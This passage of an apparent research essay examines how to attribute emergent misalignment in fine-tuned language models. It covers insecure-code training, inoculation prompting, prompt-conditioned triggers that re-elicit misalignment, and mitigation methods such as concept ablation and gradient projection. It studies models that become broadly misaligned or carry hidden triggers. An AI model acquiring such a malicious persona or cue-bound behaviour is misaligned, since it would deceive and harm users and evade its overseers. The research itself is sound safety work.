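*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that roughly 20 per cent of GPT-4o's responses were misaligned after training on the main dataset. The two insecure datasets contain identical answers, so the difference in misalignment between them must come from the requests. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to produce broad misalignment on the standard questions.

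It is less clear which feature of the requests made the difference. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison as holding the task fixed while changing the persona behind the data from a malicious actor to an educator. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the comparison changed users' messages, not a persona. In the new messages, users ask for the flaws, give a harmless reason for wanting them, and are clearly not being deceived. A dataset in which users request insecure code without giving a reason would separate the request from the purpose. One in which a teacher asks for ordinary code and receives insecure code would separate the purpose from the absence of deception.

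The comparison also changed how closely the test prompts resembled the training prompts, because the standard test questions, like the prompts in the main dataset, don't mention teaching. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational dataset with the same questions wrapped in a message about preparing class materials. The misalignment rate rose from nearly zero to 7.1 per cent, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the wrapper. So the stated purpose had partly confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data. It had probably also reduced the misalignment, because GPT-4.1 models trained on the main dataset reportedly reach about 50 per cent. The effect also depends on the model, as GPT-4o's rate with the wrapper was only 0.3 per cent.

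### Inoculation prompting

Crossed training data can be difficult or impossible to collect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed an easier approach in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. The researcher adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it at test time. The instruction already accounts for the behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to behave that way by default.

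Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during fine-tuning, the resulting model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they added an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

This is consistent with the impossibility argument. The fine-tuning data never separate Spanish from capitals, but GPT-4.1's earlier training included each without the other, and the instruction relies on what the model learned then. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that "Bob" answers in Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching prompt for "Alice", who answers in capitals, worked less well.

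Wichers and colleagues tested the method on combinations missing from the training data. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews, using only examples in which reviews that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. They reversed this correlation in the test reviews. They recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation by training with the best-worded version of an instruction to give higher scores to reviews about ambiance. Instructions that named a different concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

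Inoculation is useful for attribution as well as for training. Tan and colleagues found that including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, while a placebo instruction that mentioned writing code but didn't mention flaws did not. The malicious instruction also worked on a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, which contains nothing obviously harmful. They infer that models become misaligned because they perceive malice in the training data.

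### Whether the instruction or the change of prompt does the work

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that inoculation both asks for the unwanted behaviour and makes the training prompts different from the test prompts. A model can learn to show a behaviour only when a fixed phrase is present, whatever the phrase means. Removing the phrase would then suppress both wanted and unwanted behaviour.

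Riché and Warncke repeated and extended seven setups from the two original papers. In the insecure-code setup, an irrelevant system prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment. Training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" also reduced it significantly, although neither prompt is an instruction to behave badly. The instruction that described general misalignment did not work in this setup, contrary to Tan and colleagues' result. In the setup with Spanish and capitals, however, irrelevant prompts made both habits generalise better instead of suppressing them.

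They also tried thousands of rewordings of the inoculation instruction, so that no fixed phrase could serve as a cue. This often restored the wanted behaviour but usually brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. They conclude that the change of prompt explains part of the effect in at least some cases, but cannot say how much. Each result comes from a single random seed, and they used weaker models, so the conflict with Tan and colleagues over insecure code remains unresolved.

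A crossed design would help here too. The researcher could train separate models with an inoculating, an irrelevant and a neutral prompt, then test each model with and without its training prompt. If the model trained with the inoculating prompt shows less of the unwanted behaviour without its prompt than the model trained with the irrelevant one, the inoculating prompt's meaning matters. The tests with the prompt present would show whether the model has learned the behaviour but tied it to the prompt.

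There is good evidence that inoculated models attach the behaviour to cues. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) measured a misalignment rate of 1.2 per cent in inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen models without a system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the original malicious instruction. That instruction openly requests bad behaviour, so the high rate alone is weak evidence. Dubiński and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they also brought misalignment back with the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

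Researchers who choose test prompts for their similarity in wording to the inoculation can miss such triggers. Kwon and colleagues studied models inoculated against capital letters and ranked test prompts by how often each brought the capitals back. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this ranking had a correlation of −0.24 with the prompts' textual similarity to the inoculation and 0.90 with the similarity of the prompts' activations to those from inoculated training examples. The finding is correlational, but researchers can use activation similarity to pick prompts for the cells they would otherwise overlook.

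Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They first train the adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted trait, which supplies one of the missing combinations. They then freeze it while they train a second adapter on data with both traits, and discard the first one afterwards. In one test, every French word in the main training data was in cipher, and the final models learned some plain French without reliably learning the cipher. The method produced fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompting. Averaged over nine setups, it also gave the best trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the other, but the confidence intervals are too wide to show how large the advantage is.

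### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted concepts from a model's activations only during training. They find candidate directions with principal components or a sparse autoencoder, and a person interprets the directions and chooses which to remove. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the method cut misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

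A person has to interpret the principal components and choose which ones to remove. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that removing the leading components without interpreting them also eliminates misalignment, but destroys the model's performance on the intended task. However, the choice reintroduces confounding, because a person who sees a direction respond to two concepts that always occur together cannot tell which one it represents.

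Other tests were less favourable. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied the method to biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. The method reduced the biases only modestly, and substantial bias remained in every model. In the nine setups of Riché, Tan and colleagues, concept ablation performed worse on average than the best methods. They argue that some earlier experiments overstated how well such methods work, because any technique that limits generalisation will appear to prevent misalignment if the wanted behaviour is narrow. Their own setups therefore pair two traits that both generalise.

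Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that ablation removes a concept the model may need for the task. Their alternative also avoids labelling the unwanted concept. They fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way and find the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, given by two unit vectors *u* and *v*. Then they start again from the original model and, at each step, replace the gradient *g* (the matrix that says how to adjust the weights) with

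*g* − (*u*ᵀ*gv*) *uv*ᵀ.

This blocks new learning along that direction but keeps what the model had already learned there. The method reportedly eliminated misalignment from insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter model while retaining 98 per cent of task performance, and reduced misalignment from bad medical advice about fivefold in a smaller model.

The method works without crossed data because it assumes that the unwanted concept pushes the weights consistently in one direction, and much harder than the task does. That is plausible for a malicious persona, which safety training has made unusual, but much less plausible for evaluation and benchmark format, neither of which should be unusual for a model. The paper's theorem bounds the error in finding the direction, but part of that bound does not shrink as the dataset grows.

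### When a cell stays empty

A researcher who cannot fill a cell can still make a narrower claim. One option is trimming, which means estimating each case's probability of having the concept and dropping the cases where it is close to 0 or 1. *A First Course in Causal Inference* cites Crump and colleagues (2009) for this method. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of the prompts were emails, some with evaluation and some without, so trimming would keep the emails and give an effect of 40 points. In the running example, the probability is 0.99 in one format and 0.01 in the other, so trimming at any useful threshold would leave no prompts.

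Trimming changes the estimand to the effect among the cases that remain. D'Amour and colleagues note that the result carries over to the dropped cases if the effect is the same for every case, which is a further assumption. The remaining cases should have a description that readers can understand, such as "emails". Readers learn little about where the result applies from a description like "prompts with an estimated probability between 0.1 and 0.9".

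Sometimes a fixed threshold determines who gets the treatment, which leaves no overlap. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the example of the legal drinking age in the United States, where deaths rise abruptly at 21. Comparing people just below and just above the threshold can identify the effect at that point, if nothing else relevant changes there. A researcher could use this design, known as regression discontinuity, if a chat service added a safety notice to every prompt with a risk score above 0.8. Prompts scoring 0.79 and 0.81 should be nearly alike apart from the notice. The estimate would not apply to prompts with much lower or higher scores.

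If no part of the data has overlap, the researcher can still report bounds, even if they are as wide as the earlier range from −10 to 90 points. Readers can then see how much any single estimate depends on an assumption.

The remaining option is to attribute the behaviour to the whole bundle of concepts. The original 1,000 prompts are good evidence that evaluations in benchmark format make the model more cautious than ordinary chat does. Likewise, the broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues found can be attributed to "training on insecure code that nobody asked for", which describes what they changed more exactly than "training on malice" does. A bundle is a less satisfying explanation, and it gives no prediction for cases where only some of its concepts are present.

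### What a report should state

A reader can judge an attribution only if the report includes enough detail to show which comparisons support it:

- whether the claim concerns the training data, the prompt or the activations, and exactly which quantity the study estimates;
- how many cases fall in each combination of the concept and its likely companions, including the combinations with none;
- which sources supplied each cell, who or what wrote any new examples, and how the researchers checked them;
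- the result in every cell, with the interaction as well as the main effects, and a margin of error that accounts for differences between sources and training seeds;
- for training experiments, the prompts used in training and in testing, with results both when they match and when they differ;
- which concepts the data leave joined, and any assumption that stands in for a missing combination.
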